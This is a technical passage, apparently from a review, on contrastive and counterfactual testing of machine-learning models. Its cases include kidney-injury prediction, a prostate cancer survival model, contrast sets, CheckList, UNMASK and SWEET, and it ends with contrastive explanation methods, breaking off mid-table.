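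In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues tested a model of this type on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The model represents each record as a sequence of six-hour windows and estimates, at each window, the risk of AKI within the next 48 hours. The team wanted to know how much the model's predictions depend on the time of day of a blood test and on the other tests ordered with it.

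### What the hour of a blood test indicates

According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, hospitals collect most routine blood samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. At other hours, doctors are more likely to order a test because a patient's condition worries them. Routine morning orders usually cover a broad panel of substances, whereas urgent orders often cover a limited one. The time of a test and the range of substances it covers therefore reflect staffing, ward routine and the doctor's suspicions more directly than the condition of the patient's kidneys.

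The test data show the effect on AKI prediction:

| | Midnight to 6am | 6am to noon | Noon to 6pm | 6pm to midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI prevalence, all time points | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Creatinine samples | 332,743 | 320,068 | 89,379 | 67,765 |
| AKI prevalence where there is a creatinine sample | 6.2% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

AKI is about equally common at all hours. But among time points with a creatinine sample, it is 1.7 times as common in the evening as in the late morning, because most morning samples come from routine rounds.

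According to the same review, the hour at which a doctor orders a test sometimes predicts death better than the result does. The amount of testing is also informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 anaesthesia patients and found that those classed as severely ill had five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

The objection to using these signals is that they depend on how a particular hospital works. If a hospital moved its routine blood round to the evening, a model that had learned to associate evening samples with higher risk would give false warnings about stable patients. Even where the routine stays the same, a warning based on the doctor's own suspicion gives the doctor little new information.

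### Two edits and 15 models

The team trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry forward a summary of the past. Each network used an LSTM, SRU or UGRNN cell, the component that updates this summary, and the team trained each type with five random seeds.

They then made two edits to the test records. The first shifted the patient's whole time series by a fixed offset, so a sample from 7am might appear at 7pm, but the results and the intervals between them stayed the same. The second made this shift and also removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing AKI, leaving only CHEM-7, a common panel of seven tests that includes creatinine, in the creatinine samples. The team reasoned that neither edit should change the predictions of a model that relied only on the patient's physiology.

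They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between catching more cases and raising more false alarms, and normalised it for the rarity of AKI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the preprint gives a held-out range of 34.59 to 36.61. The lower figure is probably a mistake. It implies a spread of 2.02 points, more than the 1.74 points that the appendix gives after both edits, although the team's finding is that the edits widened the spread. Averaging the appendix's scores for the four time windows puts the weakest model at about 35.4. The same averaging reproduces the reported overall scores after the edits to within 0.1, so the window scores give a sounder comparison:

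| | Unedited | Time shifted | Time shifted and tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst model within a window | 1.14 to 1.22 | 1.40 to 1.64 | 1.64 to 1.96 |
| Average score, SRU | 35.65 | 34.87 | 33.70 |
| Average score, UGRNN | 35.57 | 35.20 | 34.35 |
| Average score, LSTM | 36.39 | 35.96 | 34.99 |

*The averages cover the four windows and five seeds, and are calculated from the preprint's appendix.*

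With both edits, scores fell and differed more between models, but no cell type lost more than about 2 points, so the models kept most of their accuracy. The SRU and UGRNN models scored nearly the same on unedited records, yet the edits lowered the SRU models' scores by almost 2 points and the UGRNN models' by only 1.2.

The seed had a smaller effect on these scores. Among five models with the same type of cell, the gap between best and worst was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points before the edits and 0.5 to 0.7 after both. The aggregate scores alone are fairly weak evidence that the seed determines a model's reliance on operational signals.

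### Two LSTMs compared patient by patient

The stronger evidence comes from two LSTMs that differ only in their seed. D'Amour and colleagues took every time point with a creatinine sample, applied both edits, and counted flipped decisions, the cases in which the edits moved the predicted risk across the threshold for a warning. When they moved samples from the early morning to the afternoon, the two models responded as follows:

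| | Warnings withdrawn | Warnings added |
|---|---|---|
| First LSTM | 1,400 | 394 |
| Second LSTM | 1,206 | 764 |
| Same patient and time in both | 423 | 103 |

The second model added almost twice as many warnings as the first, and most flips in either direction occurred for different patients and times in the two models. The models still shared more withdrawn warnings than the roughly five expected if each had withdrawn its warnings at random among the 332,743 early-morning samples. Part of this overlap arises because only predictions for patients near the threshold flip easily.

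The aggregate score could not have shown this. It measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so two models can lose the same number of points by misjudging different people. It also ignores the warning threshold, so an edit could raise every patient's predicted risk and trigger many new warnings without changing the score. Counting flips identifies the patients for whom the model's advice would change, but only a score that uses the true outcomes can show whether the advice got worse.

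The counts also help separate the effects of the two edits. In some cases the sample stayed in its original window, so only removing tests could have changed the decision. Subtracting these cases gives a rough estimate of the effect of changing the hour. When samples from between 6am and noon moved to the night, the first LSTM gave a net 217 fewer warnings and the second gave 215 more.

An edit can flip one model's prediction but not another's, even if both rely equally on the edited feature, because their original risks can differ. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, in *Analyzing the role of model uncertainty for electronic health records*, cite evidence that changing only the random seed alters the probabilities a network predicts for individuals. Suppose the warning threshold is 0.50 and two models give the same patient risks of 0.52 and 0.58. If an edit lowers both risks by 0.04, only the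 first falls below the threshold. Comparing changes in risk avoids most of this problem. The team plotted these changes too, and the second LSTM was considerably more sensitive to the edits than the first. Different original risks would also not easily explain why changing the hour had opposite net effects in the two models.

### Training without the timestamp

If equally accurate models can differ in how much they rely on the hour, it should be possible to train an accurate model that does not use it. As a preliminary check, the team trained one more LSTM on data without the timestamp. It scored 36.8, slightly above the range they had reported for the 15 models that had the timestamp.

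However, the network's internal state still contained information about the time of day without the timestamp. The team trained a small classifier to identify the time of day from that internal state, leaving the network itself unchanged. The classifier was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four equally common windows. The network could evidently infer the hour from other features, such as the number of tests, which varies over the day.

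The classifier's success shows that the information is present, but not that the AKI prediction uses it. The time shift can't settle this either, because without a timestamp, moving the whole series leaves the model's input essentially unchanged. The model would pass that test even if it inferred the hour from the pattern of laboratory tests and relied on it. To check for that reliance, a tester would have to edit the pattern itself. The result is therefore good evidence that the timestamp is unnecessary for accuracy, but weaker evidence that a model can do without the operational signal behind it.

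### Lost information and unfamiliar records

The team concede that neither factor is purely operational. Kidney function varies over the day, and the tests ordered alongside creatinine carry information about the patient's health. A model that had learned only physiology might therefore justifiably respond to both edits.

The direction of the flips suggests that this matters. Cutting a broad morning panel down to a limited one mostly lowered the predicted risk, but it should have raised the risk if the models treated a limited panel as a sign of an urgent order. For early-morning samples that stayed in their window, the first LSTM withdrew 1,417 warnings and added 251, while the second withdrew 1,560 and added 285. The deleted results may have contained real evidence of illness. Or the models may treat a large number of tests as a sign of illness in itself, which would fit the pattern that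 Rusanov and colleagues found.

A tester can separate these explanations by editing the result and the fact of testing independently. One version of the record keeps the test but replaces its result with an average value, and another removes the test. If the predicted risk falls by the same amount in both, the model was using the result. If it falls further when the test is removed, the model also relies on the test having taken place. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* addresses a similar problem with control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

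An edited record may also be unlike any real one. It might show a patient spending two weeks in hospital without a full blood count, when no such patient appears in the training data. Networks with different seeds may extrapolate to this record differently, which would widen the spread of their predictions even if none of them relied on operational signals. D'Amour and colleagues note that developers use disagreement within a group of models to detect unfamiliar inputs. A wider spread alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the record is unfamiliar or the networks differ in their reliance on operational signals.

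Doctors do order limited panels, so real records can help tell the two apart. A tester could collect unedited records that have only a limited panel at a given hour, then compare how much the models disagree on them with how much they disagree on edited records that look the same. If the models disagree far more on the edited records, unfamiliar input is the likely cause. The tester should compare disagreement rather than predicted risk, because patients who receive limited panels may be sicker.

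Removing tests from only the latest order would keep the edited record closer to real ones. A tester could also delete the same number of tests at random as a control. If random deletions change the predictions as much as the chosen ones, the models are probably reacting to missing data in general. Shifting the time of day is less likely to create an unrealistic record, since samples occur in all four windows, although a record with its whole routine moved to the night is still unusual.

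These doubts apply mainly to the removal of tests. The finding that two LSTMs with different seeds respond differently to the time of day is more secure, but it comes from comparing only two models.

### Clinicians' expectations as constraints on a prostate cancer model

Developers can remove a timestamp to keep a model from relying on it. They can also specify how a model's output should respond to features that it ought to use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* tried this with data from 85,432 men who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. The model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment.

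The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They used the majority answers and a further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features for which predicted survival should never rise as the feature increases. These include age, tumour stage, blood levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and the Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look.

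The researchers checked a trained model by setting one feature to the same value for every patient in the test set, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for each possible value. This produces a partial dependence plot, which is in effect a contrastive test averaged over thousands of matched sets. The ordinary model failed this test because its predicted survival rose and fell irregularly as tumour stage, PSA or the secondary Gleason pattern increased.

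The researchers then trained a second model with monotonic constraints on the nine features. During tree building, the constraints rule out any split on these features that would predict higher survival for patients with higher values. This guarantees the required order for each patient, whereas a partial dependence plot can only confirm it on average.

Both models had an AUC of 0.77, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor. The researchers repeated the comparison on training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients, and the two were about equal with more. The difference between the models' predictions for individual patients shrank as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero.

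To test whether such a flexible model could satisfy any nine constraints without losing accuracy, the researchers reversed the original ones, so that predicted survival could never fall as the cancer became more advanced. Accuracy then dropped at every training size. The data therefore support the general direction that the clinicians expected, but do not determine the finer shape of each curve. The constraints determine that shape with no measurable loss of accuracy.

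The partial dependence test also creates some impossible patients, because it raises the tumour stage without changing the recorded overall stage group. Under the staging rules, the most advanced tumours belong in the highest group. Some of the irregularity for tumour stage may therefore involve these impossible patients. This explanation works less well for PSA, which can vary more freely.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. For each of 216 patients, one of six clinicians saw two charts of estimated Shapley values, one from each model, and chose the prediction they thought was better. Both models had been trained on 400 patients, a sample size at which they were similarly accurate but behaved differently. The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7 per cent of the time (confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2 per cent),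 no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two sets of Shapley values were further apart. The researchers take this as a first sign that clinicians' preferences could help train such models.

The overall result is less encouraging for this type of explanation. Each chart listed the five most important features for one patient at his actual values. It could show that PSA lowered his predicted survival, but not whether a higher PSA would have lowered it further, which is what the constraints control.

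## Contrast sets and other small edits to test examples

The tests on BERT and the kidney-injury models looked for cues that researchers already suspected. Language researchers have long published sets of examples with minimal differences to test particular phenomena, such as the pronoun templates used on BERT. In 2020, a large team proposed that every new language dataset come with edited versions of its test examples, so that anyone could run the same contrastive test on any model built for the task.

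Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from a weakness in how people produce language datasets. SNLI, for example, is a set of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appear in the contradictions but almost never in the entailments, because of how the annotators wrote. The test set has the same pattern as the training set, so a model that treats "cat" as a sign of contradiction does well on both.

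They propose that the authors of a dataset take examples from their own test set and make small changes, usually ones that alter the correct answer. The result is a contrast set, a matched set that shows whether the model's answer changes where the correct answer does. Formally, the local decision boundary around a base input $x$ is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels,

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

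where $d$ is a measure of distance, and a contrast set is any sample from it. Distance between sentences is hard to define, so the team leaves it to experts to judge which edits are small.

One of their examples is a negative film review. The reviewer credits the director with ambition and vision and calls the premise promising and the jokes plentiful, but concludes that the effort comes to very little and the film never connects with its audience. In the edited version, the effort pays off, the premise is perfect, the jokes are hilarious and the film connects deeply, so the label changes to positive. A classifier that responds only to the opening praise would label both versions positive. But the edit also strengthens the praise, so a classifier that weighs positive words against negative ones could label both correctly without following the argument. Changing only the verdict would be a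 stricter test.

### Contrast consistency

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. For $n$ sets $C_1, \ldots, C_n$ and a model $f$,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \prod_{(x', y') \in C_i} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y']$$

The product is 1 if all the answers in a set are correct and 0 otherwise. In the following invented example, two models each answer 9 of 12 questions correctly, but their errors are spread differently across four sets of three questions.

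| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Model B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 75% | 25% |

Model A fails on one topic, whereas Model B makes an error near most of the base inputs. If every set contains one positive and one negative review, a model that ignores the edits completely gets one of the two right each time, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and its consistency is zero.

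Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model at or near the state of the art of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Six of them are shown here:

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency | People, original and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3, 93.9 |
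| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5, 90.3 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2, 88.4 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | |
| DROP: questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | |
| UD English: which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | |

*Scores are out of 100. The measure of correctness varies by dataset.*

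Human scores help show whether models do worse simply because the edited examples are harder. Members of the team answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and different people wrote and answered the edits. Their scores fell by 3 points or less on three datasets. On Quoref they fell by 6.8 points, almost half the model's drop of 15.1, so some of the model's drop may come from harder or less clear questions.

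The consistency scores also show what kind of errors the models made. On IMDb, the model got 6.2 per cent of the originals and 15.8 per cent of the edited reviews wrong, or 22 errors per hundred pairs. It got at least one review wrong in about 22 pairs per hundred, so it almost never got both wrong. Because the two reviews in a pair have opposite labels, getting only one wrong means giving both the same label. In nearly all the pairs it failed, therefore, the model did not change its answer when the edit changed the correct label.

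The parser's result on UD English is similar but much worse. In "ate pasta with a fork", the phrase "with a fork" describes the eating, while in "ate pasta with a sauce", "with a sauce" describes the pasta. If both scores cover the same 150 pairs, the parser got exactly one sentence right in about 76 per cent of them. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser hardly uses the content of the phrase and mostly follows a fixed preference for one of the preceding words. The same parser scores 95.7 on a standard benchmark.

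Consistency scores cannot be compared between datasets, because larger contrast sets are harder to pass. Random guessing between two answers passes a quarter of sets of two examples but under 2 per cent of sets of six. A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one, because a contrast set contains only the edits that someone thought of.

### CheckList and templates

*Beyond Accuracy* introduced CheckList in the same year, a framework that produces many more tests with less care for each. Besides the invariance and directional tests, it has minimum functionality tests, which are simple cases with known answers. The tester lists abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes templates for each. Software can then fill a template such as "The [food] was not [adjective]" from word lists to make hundreds of sentences. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote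 about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

A rule can swap one city for another without any analysis of the sentence's meaning. But according to Gardner and colleagues, automatic edits that change the correct answer usually require a model that can already do the task. They therefore recommend automating the easy edits and having experts make the others. For most of their datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours. Parsing took 15 minutes per example.

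### Training on edited examples

If a model ignores the words that determine the answer, an obvious remedy is to train it on pairs of examples that differ only in those words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020). They asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label became correct, changing no more than necessary. Classifiers trained on only the originals or only the revisions did badly on the other set, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

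That result shows that training on revisions helps with more revisions of the same kind. Later evidence is mixed on whether it also helps with other text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared augmented training data with unaugmented data of similar size. The augmented data did not improve generalisation and made models less robust on some challenge examples.

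*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) offers an explanation. Suppose that remarks about the acting match the overall verdict in 90 of 100 original reviews, and workers then reverse each verdict by rewriting only the remarks about the plot. The acting remarks match the new verdict in only 10 of the 100 revised reviews. Over all 200 reviews they match it 100 times, no better than chance, so training teaches the model to ignore them. For the same reason, the model learns to ignore a spurious cue such as the film's genre, which is the intended benefit. But training cannot distinguish a spurious cue from useful evidence that the workers happened not to edit.

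Revisions can also strengthen a spurious cue. If workers usually turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", negation is more strongly associated with contradiction in the augmented data than in the original data. Both problems arise when the edits cover too few features. A narrow set of edits is less harmful in a test set than in training data, because it misses some of the model's reliance on spurious cues but does not change the model.

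### Finding shortcuts automatically with UNMASK

By 2026, language models could write many of the edits that had once needed experts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also automate the choice of what to edit. Their main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI, in which the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. The procedure has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might correlate with a label. It writes each as a line of Python code that is true or false of any example, such as whether the two sentences have more than two words in common. From 5,000 examples it proposed 625 patterns.
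2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against a description of the pattern, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty lines. After the removal of near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. Statistical tests look for an association between each pattern and each label in 70 per cent of the sample, then repeat the test on the other 30 per cent. The ten best patterns that pass both go forward.
4. The classifier under test labels examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If it still chooses the associated label unusually often, the pattern stays on the list.
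5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the answer still holds. Failed attempts go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
6. The classifier labels both versions. For an original $x$, its edited version $x^{\text{cf}}$ and the associated label $y$, the effect is $\Delta p = p(y \mid x^{\text{cf}}) - p(y \mid x)$. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

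The first three steps describe the dataset and the last three describe the classifier. BERT relied on nine of the ten MNLI patterns, and RoBERTa, a related model with better pretraining, relied on six. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points, and removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8. An analysis of the dataset alone would have found the same ten patterns for both models.

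The tenth pattern has a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. It has the strongest association with its label, but neither model passed the threshold for relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The general point is sound, but this case is weak support for it because the test had only 27 pairs. The average fall of 7.4 points was larger than the falls for two patterns where BERT did pass the threshold, which had 75 and 78 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

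Their worked example also shows that the code detects negation by matching a fixed list of words. The original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because no one knows this style. The edited version is that they cannot use it because the style is unknown. The code treats the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". An edit like this tests reliance on the listed words, so it may underestimate how much BERT relies on negation in general.

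Film reviews served as a control. The pipeline found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that correlate strongly with the label, but removing them while preserving the review's sentiment barely changed BERT's output. The rest of the review was presumably enough to predict the sentiment. On online comments labelled for toxicity, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 66 points. This was the largest effect, yet an insult is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. The experiment can show that a classifier relies on a word, but whether the word is a spurious cue depends on the task.

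Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to retrain the classifiers. They kept the edited examples out of training, partly because of Joshi and He's results, and tried methods that rebalance the data or discourage the use of known shortcuts. One method that discourages shortcuts, product of experts, pairs the main model with a simple one that is given only the shortcuts, so that the main model gains little by learning them. They tested this method on HANS, a benchmark with many sentence pairs that share their words without one entailing the other. On these pairs, ordinary BERT models were right 9.5 per cent of the time, and the retrained ones averaged 54 per cent. But the retraining was itself underspecified, since its results on HANS varied widely with the random seed. The three retrained models scored 37, 51 and 75 per cent on these pairs, while their accuracy on MNLI had a standard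 deviation of only 0.3 points.

### Irrelevant conditions in mathematics problems

Label-preserving edits can also test models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *SWEET* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added irrelevant conditions to mathematics problems, a test that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced as NoOp. In an invented example, a baker makes 40 rolls on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, and six of Tuesday's rolls are darker than usual. The total is still 65, but a model that uses every number in the problem might subtract six.

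Five open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters solved an average of 65.2 per cent of the original problems and 53.7 per cent of the edited ones. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

To repair the models, the team collected 20 pairs in which a model solved the original but failed the edited version. They then looked for directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the failure. To find the first, they ran the model over the same solution twice, once after each version of the problem, and compared its activations at the points where its predictions of the next word differed most. To find the second, they let the model write a separate solution to each version and compared its average activations over the whole text.

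The repair changes the weights of the components that contribute most to these directions. If $d$ is a direction of length 1 and $W$ holds a component's output weights, the new weights are

$$W' = (I - dd^{\top})W$$

For instance, if $d = (1, 0)$ and $W = (3, 2)$, then $W'$ is $(0, 2)$. The component can no longer contribute along $d$, but its other output stays the same. The edit requires no further training.

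| Average over five models | Original problems | With an irrelevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.2% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning cut off at 4,096 tokens | 65.3% | 62.4% |
| SWEET | 67.2% | 65.5% |

The middle row comes from a much simpler method that stops the model's reasoning after 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and asks for an answer. It achieves about three quarters of SWEET's gain on the edited problems, so much of the original drop came from models reasoning for too long, sometimes until they reached the overall limit of 16,384 tokens. Fu and colleagues call this overthinking and distinguish it from over-integration, in which a model works the irrelevant condition into its solution.

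The first direction seems to concern over-integration. The words most closely aligned with it include "also", "given" and "additionally", and removing it cut by 77.5 per cent the share of solutions that repeated wording from the irrelevant condition. The words aligned with the second direction were mostly meaningless, so the team interpreted it from changes in the model's behaviour. Removing this direction shortened the reasoning on both versions of the problems. Both weight edits were contrastive tests of an explanation, this time with a change inside the model.

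Words like "additionally" can introduce relevant conditions as well as irrelevant ones, so the repair might train a model to ignore information it needs. Accuracy on the original problems is a partial check, because the conditions in those problems do matter. It rose slightly on average, but Qwen3-4B's score on 90 original problems from AIME, a hard American competition, fell from 54.4 to 40.0 per cent. A better check would be to add a condition in the same style that does change the answer, and test whether the repaired model uses it.

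The two averages also do not determine consistency, the share of problems solved in both versions, even though the remaining gap between them is small. With scores of 67.2 and 65.5 per cent, consistency could be anywhere from 32.7 to 65.5 per cent, because a model may fail some originals but solve their edited versions.

### Who decides whether the answer has changed

Gardner and colleagues want the people who built a dataset to write and label the edits for its contrast sets, because they know best what the task should measure. Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's output while editing. Searching for edits that change one model's decision can help explain that decision, but the resulting test set reflects that model's quirks.

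UNMASK uses a language model to make this decision. In a trial on 1,350 sentence pairs that many people had labelled, Qwen3-32B matched the majority label 80.3 per cent of the time. These pairs were chosen to be contentious, so Ravuru and Srivastava also had a graduate-level reviewer check 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted. The label was still correct for 49 of 50 toxicity comments and 45 of 50 MNLI pairs. The five MNLI failures were borderline; for example, changing "never" to "rarely" weakened a contradiction.

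Such errors can bias the result as well as add noise. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a classifier that classifies the new pair correctly will lower the probability of "contradiction", and the test will count this as reliance on the shortcut. With 10 per cent of edits faulty, a perfect classifier could show an average fall of up to 10 points, as large as many of the effects reported for MNLI. The borderline failures would probably cause much smaller shifts. RoBERTa's results are better evidence that label errors do not explain everything. It was tested on the same edited pairs as BERT, yet its output hardly changed for three patterns. If faulty edits had caused the change in BERT's output for those patterns, RoBERTa's output should have changed too.

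Wrong labels in a contrast set lower the highest consistency a model can reach. If 6 per cent of edited examples have the wrong label and the errors are independent, a perfect model passes 94 per cent of the sets with one edit but only 73 per cent of those with five.

Math problems leave less room for disagreement about the answer, but an added condition can still affect the answer more than its writer intended. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the additions for SWEET. If it had described six of the baker's rolls as burnt instead of dark, and the question had asked how many she could sell, a model would have had good reason to subtract six. People who solve the edited problem without seeing the original answer could catch such cases, much as Gardner's team did when its members answered each other's edits.

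## Contrastive explanations that search for the change that alters a decision

In a contrastive test, the tester chooses an edit and observes what happens to the output. To explain a decision, a researcher can instead choose a different output and search for an edit that produces it. If a classifier labels a film review positive, the researcher looks for the smallest change that makes the label negative, and the words that had to change are the explanation. Gardner and colleagues advised against searching for edits this way when building contrast sets, but a researcher who is explaining one model wants to find its quirks.

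### Why P rather than Q?

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, writes the full question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected instead. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a crow. The bird's beak, feathers and wings support that label, but they don't explain why the label wasn't "magpie", because magpies have them too. A good explanation would mention that the bird has no white plumage.

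Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition, which says that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, one barn burns down and a similar barn nearby does not. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but the second barn contained oxygen too, so citing it fails the condition. Citing a cigarette dropped in the first barn satisfies it.

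Some explanation methods contrast inputs, comparing the original, which receives output P, with an edited version that receives Q. Others contrast outputs, measuring which parts of a single input favour P over Q. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that this distinction is less clear when there are only two possible labels. It matters more with many labels, where deleting a word may make both P and Q less likely and leave the choice between them unchanged.

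### The smallest edit that changes the output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the contrast between inputs its standard mathematical form in 2017. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with output P, the counterfactual explanation is the solution of

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = Q$$

where $d$ measures the size of the edit, for instance the number of features it changes. The four bird-and-car predictors give these solutions:

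| Predictor | Bird in nature (1,1), output to become 0 | Car in city (0,0), output to become 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | change the object | change the object |
| b | change the background | change the background |
| (a+b)/2 | change both | change both |
| max(a,b) | change both | change either one |

At (1,1), the search reveals that max(*a*,*b*) uses both features but, like Baseline Shapley, cannot distinguish it from (*a*+*b*)/2.

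A model with two binary features has only four possible inputs, so we can check them all. But we can't check every possible sentence, and the smallest edit that changes a classifier's output may produce gibberish. In practice, we have to restrict the search to realistic edits and accept a small one that may not be the smallest.

### Minimal edits to text with MiCE

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) use a second language model, the editor, to keep the edits realistic. They first train it on labelled texts. In each text, they hide the 20 to 55 per cent of words that matter most to the label, judged by the classifier's gradients, and train the editor to fill the gaps when given the label. The editor thus learns which words suit each label in a given context.

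To explain a decision, they hide the most influential words again but give the editor the label Q, which is always the classifier's second most probable label. A binary search chooses four levels of masking, and the editor writes 15 versions at each. If the classifier labels none of the versions Q, the three that come closest go into another round, with at most three rounds in total.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built on RoBERTa:

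| Task | Classifier accuracy | Inputs where an edit produced Q | Average edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 84.0% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

*Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. A fluency of 1 means that a separate language model predicts the edited text as well as the original.*

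Even without its training, the editor changed the label of 99.5 per cent of the film reviews, but its edits were about twice as large on average. Enough rewriting will change almost any decision, so a changed label is informative only if the edit is small.

Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with the human edits in Gardner's contrast set for film reviews. On 76 reviews where the human edit also changed the classifier's label, the human edits altered 14.9 per cent of the text on average and the MiCE edits 17.9 per cent. MiCE therefore missed smaller edits in at least some cases. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are not strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough to change the label.

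The most useful finding concerned numerical ratings. MiCE changed the "7/10" at the end of one warm review to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction became negative. The text was still overwhelmingly positive, so the correct label had not changed and the classifier had failed on a label-preserving edit. Ross and colleagues then searched the 902 reviews with very small edits for words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than their overall frequency would predict. Edits towards a negative label tended to remove "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", and edits towards a positive label tended to remove "4/10".

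This is good evidence that the classifier uses ratings when a review contains one. It is weaker evidence about how much ratings matter overall, because the analysis selected reviews in which a tiny change was enough to alter the decision, and changing a rating is a likely way to make one. A forward test could measure their overall effect by changing only the rating in every review that has one.

### Projecting onto the difference between two labels

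Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, contrast outputs. A neural classifier turns the input into a vector $h$, and its last layer scores each label $y$ as $w_y \cdot h$, where $w_y$ is a vector of weights for that label. The classifier ranks P above Q exactly when $u \cdot h > 0$, where $u = w_P - w_Q$. Everything in $h$ at right angles to $u$ raises or lowers both scores equally, so Jacovi and colleagues discard it by projecting $h$ onto $u$:

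$$C(h) = \frac{u u^{\top}}{u^{\top} u}\, h$$

They then remove a feature from the input or from $h$ and measure the effect on the choice between the two labels. If $p$ gives the probabilities before the removal and $q$ those after it, the score is

$$\delta = \frac{p_P}{p_P + p_Q} - \frac{q_P}{q_P + q_Q}$$

Suppose a classifier predicts occupations from biographies, and $h$ has two components, one for medical vocabulary and one for references to teeth. The weights are (2,2) for "dentist", (2,0) for "surgeon" and (0,0) for "accountant". For a biography with $h = (1,1)$, the classifier predicts "dentist".

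| Question | u | δ without medical vocabulary | δ without references to teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why dentist rather than surgeon? | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.38 |
| Why dentist rather than accountant? | (2, 2) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

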